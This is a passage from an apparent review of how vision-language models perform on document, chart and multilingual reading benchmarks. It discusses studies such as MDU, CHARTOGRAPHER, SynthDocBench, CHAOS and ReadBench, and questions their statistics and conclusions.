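Even so, the drop to +0.09 is almost exactly what one would expect if the models differed only in general ability. Suppose every task score combined one shared ability with unrelated noise, and every pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.66. Each task would then have a correlation of 0.79 with the mean of 11 others, and the formula would give (0.66 − 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63), or about +0.08. The drop is therefore not evidence of many separate skills. Once a user knows how good a model is overall, its score on one task usually adds little information about its score on another.

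Other studies also find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks. *DatBench* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.90 between scores on chart questions and on general image questions across 26 vision-language models.

MDU's better evidence of separate skills comes from pairs of similar tasks. After the adjustment, the average correlation is +0.38 for pairs in the same category, such as table and figure questions, and +0.07 for other pairs. Gabburo and colleagues shuffled the labels 20,000 times and found a difference this large in only about 0.9% of the shuffles. But similar tasks often share a scoring rule, which could produce some of the extra correlation. An average score is therefore a sensible way to shortlist general-purpose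 models, but a user should then compare the models' scores on the task in question, especially if the shortlist includes models built for transcription.

**Consistency across datasets.** Joshi, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Can Argus Judge Them All?*, propose measuring consistency directly. The July 2026 version of their paper presents ARGUS-EVAL, which scores it as:

consistency = 1 − average of (|score on a dataset − mean score| ÷ mean score)

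A model that scores 80 on each of two datasets has a consistency of 1, while one that scores 100 and 60 has a consistency of 0.75. ARGUS-EVAL also measures how much of its score a model keeps when the images or text are altered.

Joshi and colleagues tested five small or old models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the highest average score, 0.864, just ahead of Gemma 3 4B at 0.851. Gemma kept slightly more of its score under alterations, 90.1% against 89.0%, and came first in the combined rating. Gemma's first place is hard to trust, partly because the paper gives no formula for the combined rating. Also, adding Qwen's robustness score of 0.890 lowers its rating from 0.879 to 0.861, which no weighted average could produce.

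The study also used photographs and synthetic scenes shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, not documents or charts. Its distinction between a high score and a consistent one is useful, but its ranking has little relevance to document work.

### Differences between languages

English was the best language for 34 of MDU's 45 open-weight models, and German was the worst for 42. The average score across all 45 was 55.7 in English, 53.8 in Spanish, 53.3 in Italian, 52.5 in French and 50.6 in German. These averages leave out the two classification tasks, which have too few examples per language.

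Larger models score higher in all five languages, but the gap between their best and worst languages is nearly as wide. It averages 5.7 points for models below 10 billion parameters and 5.2 points for those above 40 billion. The gap varies more between individual models than with size: it is only 2.2 points for Qwen3.6-27B but 10.5 for Keye-VL-8B.

Adjusting for the subjects of the documents hardly changed the gap, even though law makes up 4.9% of the English examples and 35.9% of the Italian ones. The scoring may have contributed, since rules based on matching words could penalize German answers more because of the language's long compounds and varied endings. MDU draws on general web documents, so the gaps could differ for specialist material, such as the French financial documents that other researchers have tested.

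The five languages all use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training data. *MInfoVisQA* (November 2026), a benchmark of questions about information-rich images, shows that the gaps can be much larger in other languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 both averaged about 80.4% across its languages, but the difference between best and worst language was 7.8 points for Gemini and 20.3 for Kimi. In Telugu, a language of southern India, Gemini scored 77.3% and Kimi 64.1%.

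*MInfoVisQA* also tested models with questions and answers in English but image text in another language. All 25 models did worse than they did with English images. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 4.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 13.0 for the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. GPT-6 Astra still scored higher than Gemini on the foreign-language images, 82.5% against 81.3%, because its score on English images was higher. Choosing a model for documents in several languages therefore requires the score for each language, since the average and the size of the drop are not enough to identify the better model.

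### From one page to several

Nine of MDU's tasks come in both single-page and multi-page versions. The multi-page examples average only about four pages, but most models did worse on them.

| Task | Average change with several pages |
|---|---|
| Transcription | −15.3 |
| Translation | −12.1 |
| Conversion to Markdown | −9.1 |
| Summarization | −5.8 |
| Table questions | −5.4 |

All 45 models lost points on translation, and 41 lost points on transcription. Both tasks require a model to reproduce the whole document, so a model that skips one page of four would lose about 25 points on that document. A table question may need only one of the pages, which could explain why models lost fewer points on table questions.

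Classification was the exception. The models did better at identifying a document's type and subject from several pages than from one, even though they had more labels to choose from. More pages provide more clues, and the answer is still a single label.

The single-page and multi-page examples come from different documents, which may explain some of these differences. But the losses in transcription are large enough that sending pages one at a time is a sensible precaution when the task allows it.

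### OCR or a vision-language model, by document type

*DISCO* (Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues, March 2026) compared VLMs with OCR programs on several kinds of document. The VLMs were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which now have stronger successors. The main OCR programs were Microsoft's Azure Document Intelligence and two versions of Mistral OCR.

The first comparison was of transcription, scored by character error rate, the number of character edits needed to correct the output divided by the length of the correct text. The rate can exceed 1 if the output contains a lot of extra text. Each figure is an average over the systems of one kind.

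| Material | OCR | VLM, general prompt | VLM, prompt for this material |
|---|---|---|---|
| English handwriting | 0.099 | 0.175 | 0.151 |
| Text in photographs, ten language categories | 3.193 | 2.044 | 0.512 |
| French medical prescriptions | 0.708 | 0.658 | 0.658 |

**Handwriting.** OCR was clearly better on average, but the best VLM was just as good. With a prompt written for handwriting, GPT-5 mini had an error rate of 0.080 and got 11.0% of whole words wrong, compared with 0.087 and 30.5% for the better Mistral program. The same prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate from 0.163 to 0.201, so a prompt that works for one model may make another less accurate.

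On photographs containing text in several languages, the VLMs did much better on average than the OCR programs, especially with a suitable prompt. The OCR average includes Donut, an older model that performed very badly here, so the gap is smaller for good OCR programs. GPT-5 mini still did better than Azure's OCR on Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Korean, but Azure did better on the 24 samples in Latin script. The images show scenes rather than pages, so the results may not carry over to ordinary documents.

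**Medical forms.** Neither approach had a clear advantage on prescriptions. The error rates are hard to interpret because the VLMs often returned labeled fields, such as the product name and dose unit, and the scoring counted labels that weren't in the plain-text reference as errors. Benkirane and colleagues therefore also searched the output for common medical terms. The VLMs captured "mg" and the French word for "tablet" every time, but "fois par jour" (times per day) only 4% of the time. They may have worded the frequency differently, but anyone using such output would need to check it, because the frequency is part of the dose.

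The second comparison covered three approaches to question answering. The first ran OCR and gave the text to a language model. The second used a VLM to transcribe the page, and a model then answered from the transcript. The third sent the image directly to a VLM. The table shows how often the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response.

| Material | OCR, then answer | VLM transcript, then answer | Answer from the image |
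|---|---|---|---|
| Single pages (DocVQA) | 84.1% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| Infographics (InfographicVQA) | 73.5% | 63.7% | 77.8% |
| Multi-page documents (DUDE) | 51.7% | 48.8% | 49.8% |

On single pages and infographics, working directly from the image gave the best results. Transcribing infographics with a VLM led to much worse results, probably because a transcript can separate a number from the icon or shape that gives it meaning.

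Benkirane and colleagues conclude that OCR is more reliable for long documents, but their evidence is weak. The OCR approach led by only about two points on 404 questions, and they estimate in the first version of the paper that even 500 samples can reliably detect only differences of 7 to 9 points. Changing the prompt had a bigger effect, raising the OCR approach's score from 47.0% to 56.2%. The higher score came from responses that averaged 366 characters, about 20 times the length of the reference answers, and a longer response has more chances to include the right words.

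The choice of OCR program can matter more than the choice between OCR and a VLM. On infographic questions, the same model scored 75.4% with Azure's text and 36.8% with text from the better Mistral program. The newer version of Mistral OCR was also worse than the older one. On DocVQA, with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 55.5%. DISCO's results therefore apply to particular programs and prompts. SynthDocBench's text-only control measures more directly what the page image contributes.

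The case for specialized software may be stronger for old documents. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), Marker, a program trained to convert documents, transcribed historical sources most accurately, followed by conventional OCR. The best VLM setup, which used Qwen3-VL, reached a character accuracy of only 47.8%. Another VLM setup, using MiniCPM-V, made more errors on one type of document than there were characters to transcribe.

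Despite these poor results, VLMs can be good at transcription. The best transcription scores in MDU, on PDFs from the web, come from Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from small VLMs trained to transcribe documents. For historical scans or handwriting, it is worth comparing a specialized program with a VLM on a few pages before processing a whole collection.

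## Controlled experiments that change one thing at a time

Difficult charts in real reports often appear in long, dense or badly scanned documents, so a wrong answer about one can have several causes. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one factor, such as the numbers in a chart or the sharpness of an image, and keeping everything else the same. The results are reliable only to the extent that the other factors stay fixed, and a change meant to affect one factor often affects others.

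### Redrawing charts with new data

A model can correctly answer a question about a published chart without reading it, by guessing or by remembering the figures from its training data. *CHARTOGRAPHER* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by changing the numbers in charts from ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum while keeping the design and question the same.

GPT-5.2 did most of the redrawing. It turned each chart image into a table of data and a program that draws the chart from that table. It then compared the drawing with the original and corrected its work, up to five times. Human reviewers settled the difficult cases and rejected drawings missing information needed to answer the question. For each accepted chart, GPT-5.2 wrote one program to generate new data in the same categories and another to calculate the answer from the data. Running these programs with ten random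 seeds produced ten variants of each chart, each with its answer.

The method worked for 321 of the 335 sampled charts, which gave 440 chart questions and 4,400 variants. Most of the rejected charts were extremely dense or had unusual custom designs, so the results provide little evidence about such charts.

Redrawing a chart also changes its fonts, colors and sharpness, so as a control, Jiang and colleagues redrew each chart with its original data and asked the same question again. They checked all the redrawn ChartMuseum charts by hand and found that all 142 questions were still answerable and 138 were about as hard as before. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy in percent.

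| Source of charts | Questions | Original | Redrawn, same data | Redrawn, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 150 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 91.6 |
| CharXiv | 148 | 77.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| ChartMuseum | 142 | 70.4 | 71.8 | 55.4 |

New data made little difference on ChartQA and CharXiv, but lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 15 points on ChartMuseum. Redrawing alone does not explain the drop, because the model did slightly better on the redrawn ChartMuseum charts than on the originals. All 15 models in the study scored lower on the ChartMuseum variants, but the drop was statistically significant for only seven, all of them closed models.

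GPT-5.4's overall score rose on the CharXiv variants, even though it got only 84.8% of them right when it had answered the original question correctly. The increase came from variants of questions it had originally got wrong, about 65% of which it answered correctly. Redrawing the same data did not help GPT-5.4, so the new data may have made some of these questions easier.

When GPT-5.4 had answered a question correctly on the original chart, it answered 63.4% of the variants correctly on ChartMuseum, compared with 95.2% on ChartQA. Jiang and colleagues treat failures on the variants as a sign that the model has not learned to do the task in general. But some correct answers are lucky, so a fair baseline is how often a model still answers correctly when the chart is redrawn with the same data. The next table shows that comparison for all 15 models pooled, including only questions that a model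 had answered correctly on the original chart.

| Source of charts | Still correct, same data | Correct, new data |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 95% | 90% |
| CharXiv | 83% | 67% |
| ChartMuseum | 78% | 55% |

On ChartMuseum, more than a fifth of the models' correct answers became wrong when the models saw a cosmetically different copy of the same chart. Accuracy fell another 23 points when the chart had new data, so about half of the loss appeared before any number changed.

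The models had the most trouble with questions that depend on shapes and positions. When GPT-5.4 had answered the original correctly, it also answered 85.2% of the variants correctly if the answer came from printed text, but only 51.1% if it came from visual features. The gap was wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 95.2% and 46.8%. If a chart has its values printed on it, a correct answer on one version is therefore a fairly good sign that the model will also handle next quarter's version.

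### Old answers and new mistakes

If a model has memorized a chart, it will tend to repeat its old answer when the data change. On ChartMuseum variants whose originals it had answered correctly, GPT-5.4 wrongly repeated its old answer 9.1% of the time and gave a new wrong answer 27.5% of the time. New wrong answers also outnumbered repeated ones on average for the closed and open-weight models.

| Source of charts | Closed: old answer | Closed: new wrong answer | Open-weight: old answer | Open-weight: new wrong answer |
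|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 0.5% | 6.6% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| CharXiv | 6.0% | 21.4% | 14.9% | 37.8% |
| ChartMuseum | 9.4% | 32.7% | 15.8% | 43.2% |

Even repeating the old answer is weak evidence that a model has memorized it. If a question has four possible answers and the right one has changed, a model that picks a wrong answer at random will pick the old one a third of the time. For GPT-5.4 on ChartMuseum, old answers made up only a quarter of the errors. The comparison is rough, since some questions have many possible answers and the old answer is still right on some variants, but it shows that a fair number of repeats could be accidental.

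Jiang and colleagues looked for further evidence in the models' explanations. One question asks which "time waster" lasts longest on a chart of the ages at which a person does various activities. The correct answer is watching TV on the original chart but not on a variant, yet GPT-5.4 chose watching TV on the variant too and justified it in nearly the same words. Across 504 comparisons, explanations that led to a repeated answer also repeated far more of the original's factual claims than explanations that led to a new mistake. Memory would produce this pattern, but so would misreading two charts that look alike, because a model that reaches the same conclusion will usually give similar reasons for it. Jiang and colleagues accept that their evidence cannot distinguish between these two causes.

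Some variants are also harder than the original. In one chart of metal prices, the original peak falls in May 2024, a month printed on the axis. In a variant, the peak falls in December 2024, which has no label, so the reader has to infer the month from the labels on either side. GPT-5.4 got this right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the nearest printed month, November. Randomly generated data may also lack the obvious high point or trend that published charts often have. People checked the redrawn originals but did not take the test on the variants, so nobody knows how much of the 15-point drop careful human readers would also show.

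The study also compares nine closed models with six open-weight ones. On the original charts, the closed models scored higher by about 9 points on ChartQA, 24 on CharXiv and 29 on ChartMuseum. All six open-weight models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so the effect of openness can't be separated from the effect of size. Even so, Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher on ChartMuseum than the closed GPT-4o, both on the original charts (38.0% against 34.5%) and with new data (33.9% against 28.7%).

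### Reports made for testing

SynthDocBench, which Verma and colleagues published in July 2026, includes larger open-weight models, and one of them ranks second. Its 200 reports are synthetic and average 51 pages, 17 charts and about 20,600 words. A language model writes each report and creates every chart in two forms, a visible drawing and a hidden record of its data. The reference answers come from the hidden records, so nobody has to read them off the charts. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 questions and accepted 96.

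The 1,788 questions fall into three groups of almost equal size. Chart questions require reading a chart or table. Complex questions combine two to four pieces of evidence from different parts of the report. Cross-modal questions require matching a statement in the text to a chart elsewhere. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 10, and a grade of 6 or more counted as correct.

| Model | All questions | Chart | Complex | Cross-modal |
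|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5 | 75.9 | 78.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 65.5 | 71.3 | 69.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.6 | 64.2 | 61.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 45.7 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6 | 45.7 | 36.0 | 34.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 38.3 | 45.6 | 39.7 | 29.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 33.7 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o, extracted text only | – | 29.7 | 79.8 | – |

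The open-weight Qwen3.5-VL-122B beat GPT-5.4 by 23 points, which supports the suspicion that model size explains much of the gap in the Chartographer study. Cross-modal questions were hardest for every model except Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which failed almost all the complex ones.

Models with similar scores on one kind of chart question could score very differently on another. GPT-4o correctly answered 72.4% of questions about trends and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.4%, but on questions that asked for an exact value, GPT-4o scored 27.1% and Gemini 78.4%. In one report, a chart has a bar with printed figures showing that a detector identified 26% of AI-written texts and missed 74%. When asked what share the detector missed, GPT-4o answered 43%, which appears nowhere on the chart, and Qwen3-VL-235B answered 26%, the figure from the wrong segment.

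In the text-only control, shown in the last row of the table, GPT-4o received text extracted from the PDF instead of page images. Its accuracy rose from 36.0% to 79.8% on complex questions but fell from 45.7% to 29.7% on chart questions. Complex questions in this benchmark therefore largely test how well a model reads the text on the page. Given the extracted text, GPT-4o could combine evidence from different sections about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro did from the images.

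The result for complex questions holds despite flaws in the comparison. Verma and colleagues dropped 263 questions from the text-only run because of processing failures. Even if all 263 were complex questions that GPT-4o would have got wrong, its text-only accuracy on complex questions would be about 45%, still above the 36.0% from images. They also cut each text off at 60,000 characters, roughly half of an average report, which makes the 79.8% more impressive. Because of this cutoff, GPT-4o never received the text around many of the later charts, so the control probably understates how many chart questions can be answered from text alone.

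GPT-4o's scores with and without images differ by 16 points. Verma and colleagues also compare its text-only score of 29.7% with Gemini's 75.9% from images, and take the 46-point difference as proof that visual perception is the main bottleneck. But that difference also includes everything else that Gemini does better than GPT-4o.

One of the main findings listed in the paper's abstract is a sharp drop in scores as documents get longer, but none of the paper's tables breaks scores down by length. The text also says that accuracy falls steadily over five levels of difficulty for every model except Gemini, but in the results table no model's accuracy falls at every step. Seven of the eight models did do worst at the hardest level. The exception, GPT-5.4, did worst at the easiest level, reading off a single value (23.1%), and best at the middle level (50.1%).

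The absolute scores also depend on which model grades the answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the same answers instead of GPT-5, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 13.5 points and Qwen3-VL-235B's by 15.6. Gemini's grading gave scores within 3.5 points of those from GPT-5. The order of the models didn't change in these checks, so the ranking depends less on the judge than the percentages do.

### Where the chart is in the document

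Language models sometimes use information from the middle of a long text less well than information near the beginning or end. Verma and colleagues report a similar effect for charts. They grouped the chart questions by whether the chart was in the first, middle or last third of the charts in its report. The abstract counts six models, but the table includes all eight, and the middle third was hardest for five of those eight.

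Each third has only 184, 237 or 176 questions, so chance alone could produce differences of several points. For two thirds with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and question counts n₁ and n₂, the standard error of the difference is:

√(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8% on the first third and 71.7% on the middle third. This drop of 7.1 points is within the 95% margin of 8.2 points, which is 1.96 times the standard error of 4.2 points. The table shows the same calculation for every model.

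| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third | Drop from first to middle | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 71.7 | 78.4 | 7.1 | ±8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 82.0 | 63.5 | 66.0 | 18.5 | ±8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67.4 | 57.8 | 69.3 | 9.6 | ±9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 41.9 | 46.8 | 2.1 | ±9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 48.9 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 4.6 | ±9.6 |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.1 | 46.0 | 45.5 | −0.9 | ±9.6 |
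| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 7.6 | ±9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.4 | 13.5 | 18.8 | 3.9 | ±7.0 |

Only Qwen3.5-VL-122B shows a drop too large to attribute to chance. The drop for Qwen3-VL-235B is just outside its margin of error, which is weak evidence when eight models are tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a different pattern, falling 11.7 points from the first third to the last, with a margin of error of 9.8 points.

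Small drops in several models are not independent evidence of a real effect, because the models all answered the same questions. A few unusually hard charts in the middle third would lower all their scores together. The experiment does not rule this out, because it compares different charts in different places. A proper test would move the same chart from page 5 to page 25 to page 45 and repeat the question, which would be easy with synthetic reports. Until someone does this, there is little evidence that most of these models do worse on charts in the middle of a report.

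### How the pages reach the model

The evidence that presentation matters is much stronger. Verma and colleagues stacked five pages in one tall strip instead of sending each page as a separate image, partly to fit every service's input limits. They then tested other numbers of pages on three models, using the same questions and reports.

| Pages per image | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
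|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 25.8 |
| 2 | 47.4 | 39.6 | 28.8 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 38.6 | 31.4 |
| 10 | 79.2 | 35.4 | 31.2 |

Gemini's accuracy more than doubled as the number of pages per image rose from one to ten. It scored slightly below GPT-4o with one page per image but led by almost 44 points with ten. Gemini's first place in the main results therefore depends on the number of pages per image.

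Verma and colleagues conclude that models need context from several pages at once, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a model that receives every page as a separate image has the same information. According to their appendix, single-page images spread the document over many turns of the conversation, so changing the number of pages per image may have changed more than the layout. GPT-4o did best with two pages per image and Claude with five. They tested the other five models only with five.

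The wording of the prompt also mattered. The default instructions told the models to answer in two to four sentences without explaining their reasoning, and to say so if the answer was not in the document. Without these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 31.4% to 42.2% overall and from 33.7% to 51.5% on complex questions. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points, and Gemini's score hardly changed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's score by 5.5 points but lowered Gemini's by 2.3.

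The charts' style may also favor Gemini. They all use the same web drawing software, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini may have seen many similar charts during training. Anyone choosing a model for long reports would do better to test two or three ways of sending the pages than to rely on this benchmark's ranking.

### Blurred, speckled and shrunken images

Charts in everyday use may be photographed at an angle, photocopied or printed on a machine that is running out of ink. *CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025) imitated such damage on ChartQA's test charts, applying ten kinds, including blur, warping, faded colors, shadows and speckles, at three strengths each.

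A study with 42 people set the damage strengths. Each participant started with the most heavily damaged version of a chart and moved to milder ones until they could answer a question about it. At the easy strength, at least 90% of participants could answer. The medium strength is where the largest number first succeeded, and the hard strength is the heaviest damage at which anyone did, so most people could not read the hard charts. The strengths are approximate because the study used only one chart and question for each kind of damage.

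| Model | Undamaged | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.8 | 85.5 | 75.2 | 49.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | 85.1 | 81.0 | 67.8 | 38.7 |
| ChartMoE (8B) | 84.5 | 78.5 | 63.4 | 38.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 81.3 | 77.4 | 67.2 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 45.5 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. Moured and colleagues describe the models as highly sensitive to minor distortions and report a loss of at least 4% even from easy damage. Their table shows smaller losses for some models, including 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.6 for GPT-4o. Speckles lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 10 points, and none of the other nine kinds of easy damage lowered it by more than 3.

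At the hard strength, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score depended heavily on the kind of damage. It scored 80.2 on faded charts, 65.5 on charts with shadows or glare, 36.6 on charts with speckles and 16.2 on charts with motion blur. Fading hardly mattered because only about 2% of ChartQA's questions depend on color. It could matter much more on a chart with many colored lines, and in the human study three quarters of the participants gave a wrong answer about a faded line chart.

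Scores on heavily damaged images overstate how much the models could read. Moured and colleagues also gave four models completely black images, and the models still scored between 10.6 and 15.6. Some correct answers came from general knowledge, such as heart disease being the leading cause of death in the United States, and others were numerical guesses that fell within the 5% margin. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 12.1 on black images and 16.2 with heavy motion blur, so it could read almost nothing in the blurred images. When models could not see what they needed, for example because a shifted image had cut off part of the chart, they often invented a plausible answer instead of saying so.

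Moured and colleagues also conclude that models specialized for charts are more fragile than general ones. This may be true, but some of the evidence looks like an error. ChartLlama, a specialized model, scored 18.3 on one set of questions when the charts were slightly faded and 77.5 on the same questions when they were severely faded. ChartMoE, another specialized model, is a better example, and its losses were only a little larger than those of InternVL2-8B, a general model.

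Low resolution had a smaller effect in newer experiments, as long as the text stayed readable. When Jiang and colleagues shrank their redrawn ChartMuseum charts to half the width and height, the average accuracy of five GPT models fell only from 53.5% to 51.1%. GPT-5.4 fell more, from 71.8% to 66.2%, but that is a difference of just eight questions.

Higher resolution did not always improve scores. In SynthDocBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.6% at 72 dots per inch, 72.5% at 144 and 68.3% at 216. Verma and colleagues attribute the drop at 216 to the heavier compression needed to keep larger images under a 4-megabyte limit.

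### The same words as text and as an image

The simplest controlled experiment on reading gives a model the same words twice, once as text and once as an image of that text. In *ReadBench*, Clavié and Brand (2025) did this with five existing text benchmarks, running nine models three times each. They kept the questions as text. For long tasks, they turned the passages into images of A4 pages in 12-point Arial, and for short multiple-choice tasks, they turned only the answer options into images.

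The table shows how much, in percent, the models' scores on five benchmarks changed when images replaced text. One of the benchmarks, BABILong, hides simple facts in a long passage and asks the model to find or combine them.

| Model | All one-page inputs | BABILong, one page | 2–3 pages | 8 or more pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.5 | −7.9 | −8.6 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.0 | −11.6 | −11.5 | −5.7 |
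| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.4 | −8.6 | −30.6 | −20.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.3 | −7.1 | −26.9 | −23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −2.9 | −5.5 | −1.7 | −12.3 |

Clavié and Brand conclude that models can handle one page of text but do much worse with several. Length seems to matter for the two Gemini models, but much of the apparent effect for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from differences between the one-page and multi-page tasks. The one-page average consists largely of multiple-choice questions in which only the options are images. On BABILong, where the passage itself is an image, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about as much on one page as on two or three.

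The samples are also small, with at most 35 examples from each part of a benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 24.3% on inputs of four or five pages, 2.7% on six or seven, and 23.5% on eight or more, a pattern that the number of pages can't plausibly explain.

In this test, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about the same at 72 pixels per inch as at 300. This fits the other evidence on small print, because capitals in 12-point type are still more than 8 pixels tall at 72 pixels per inch, and current models can usually read smaller letters. The result does not apply to footnotes.

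Different models had trouble with different questions. In *TIL*, a blog post about the benchmark, Clavié and Brand (2025) report that over a third of the questions they examined gave different results as text and as images for only one of the nine models, and no question did so for more than seven. Comparing the answers of two unrelated models might therefore catch some reading errors. But ordinary variation between runs would also produce scattered disagreements like these, so the benefit could be smaller than it appears.

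Newer studies confirm the loss and show that it varies widely between models. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,500 questions into images and tested more than 30 models.

| Model | Question as text | Question as an image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9 | 80.3 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6 | 75.5 | −4.1 |
| GLM-4.6V | 73.9 | 71.3 | −2.6 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9 | 58.2 | −13.7 |
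| GPT-5.2 | 69.5 | 57.8 | −11.7 |

Larger models did not always lose less, since the 241-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 lost the most of these five. Type size and font also affected scores. In preliminary tests, models did best with 32- to 48-point type and worst with 9-point type, and a font that imitates handwriting lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on one set of questions from 68.5% to 64.5%.

An image also takes up more tokens than the words it replaces, and the longer input might itself lower accuracy. *TokenSwap* (2026) tested this separately. Replacing words in a question with one image lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, and using several images lowered it by around 20. Making the input longer without images changed accuracy by no more than a point.

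*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a better explanation, at least for some models. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of a set of school math problems given as text but only 30.7% when they were given as images. When it first transcribed the image and then answered from its transcript, it solved 94.8%, so it could read the problems. Its responses averaged 617 characters for text and 32 for images, which means that it did worse on images because it mostly skipped the working and guessed at the result.

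To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues trained the model to respond to problems shown as images with the kind of solutions it gives when the same kind of problem arrives as text. They left the vision encoder unchanged, so the model could not have learned to see better. Its accuracy on images rose to 92.7%. Users can try a simpler version of this remedy by asking the model to show its working, although step-by-step prompts had mixed results in SynthDocBench, which suggests that this won't help every model.

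Transcribing first doesn't help every model either. GPT-5.2 solved the math problems about as well from images (96.5%) as from text (95.8%), and making it transcribe the image before answering lowered its score to 68.2%.

Most of these experiments use artificial images of text. Sun and colleagues argue that real pages cause less trouble, but their results are mixed. When Wikipedia pages were given as screenshots instead of text, GPT-5.2 fell from 97.5% to 94.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B from 95.0% to 84.5%. With pages from scientific papers, all five models tested did better from images than from text, and GPT-5.2 rose from 51.9% to 77.3%. A gain of 25 points is hard to explain by better reading of the same words. The page images probably had something the text version lacked, such as a clearer layout or a better selection of pages.

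GPT-5.2's results also differ sharply between studies. Sun and colleagues tested it on general-knowledge questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and its score fell 1.4 points when they showed the questions as images instead of text. Liu, Feng and colleagues also drew on MMLU for their questions without pictures, and on those its score fell 13 points. The two teams used different selections of questions, image layouts and prompts, any of which could explain the gap.

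## Repeated runs of the same question

A model may answer differently from one run to the next, even with the same image, question and prompt, because most services choose each token partly at random. When the question is easy for the model, only the wording changes. If the model can barely read a number, it may answer 1,284 in one run and 1,234 in the next. Asking each question only once can't reveal this variation, so some researchers now ask every question several times.

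### Three scores from the same attempts

Suppose a model attempts a question n times and gets c of the attempts right. Pass@1 is the single-try accuracy, the chance that one attempt is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k, the all-correct rate, is the chance that all k are right:

pass@1 = c ÷ n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

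C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and it is zero when k is larger than n.

If a model gets five of six attempts right, its pass@1 is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts. Each choice includes at least three right answers, so pass@4 is 1. Five of the 15 include four right answers, so pass^4 is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. The table gives the scores for every possible result.

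| Right attempts out of six | One try (pass@1) | At least one right in four (pass@4) | All four right (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising 0.83 to the fourth power gives 0.48, but this method produces scores that are too high on average. If a model has an even chance of being right on every attempt, its true chance of four right answers in a row is 0.06. With six attempts, estimates from this method would average 0.13, while those from the formula would average 0.06.

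Pass@k suits tasks where a right answer is easy to recognize. For example, a programmer can run four candidate programs and keep the one that works. Someone who asks for a number from a report usually can't tell which of four answers is right without looking it up, so pass^k is more useful for documents. The HumanSightBench scores for charts are pass@3 scores, since they count the best of three tries.

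### Easy questions, asked again and again

In November 2026, Google published a benchmark built around the all-correct rate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what color the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture. The variants test the same skill, though the answer may differ. Every model attempted each question six times, without tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers.

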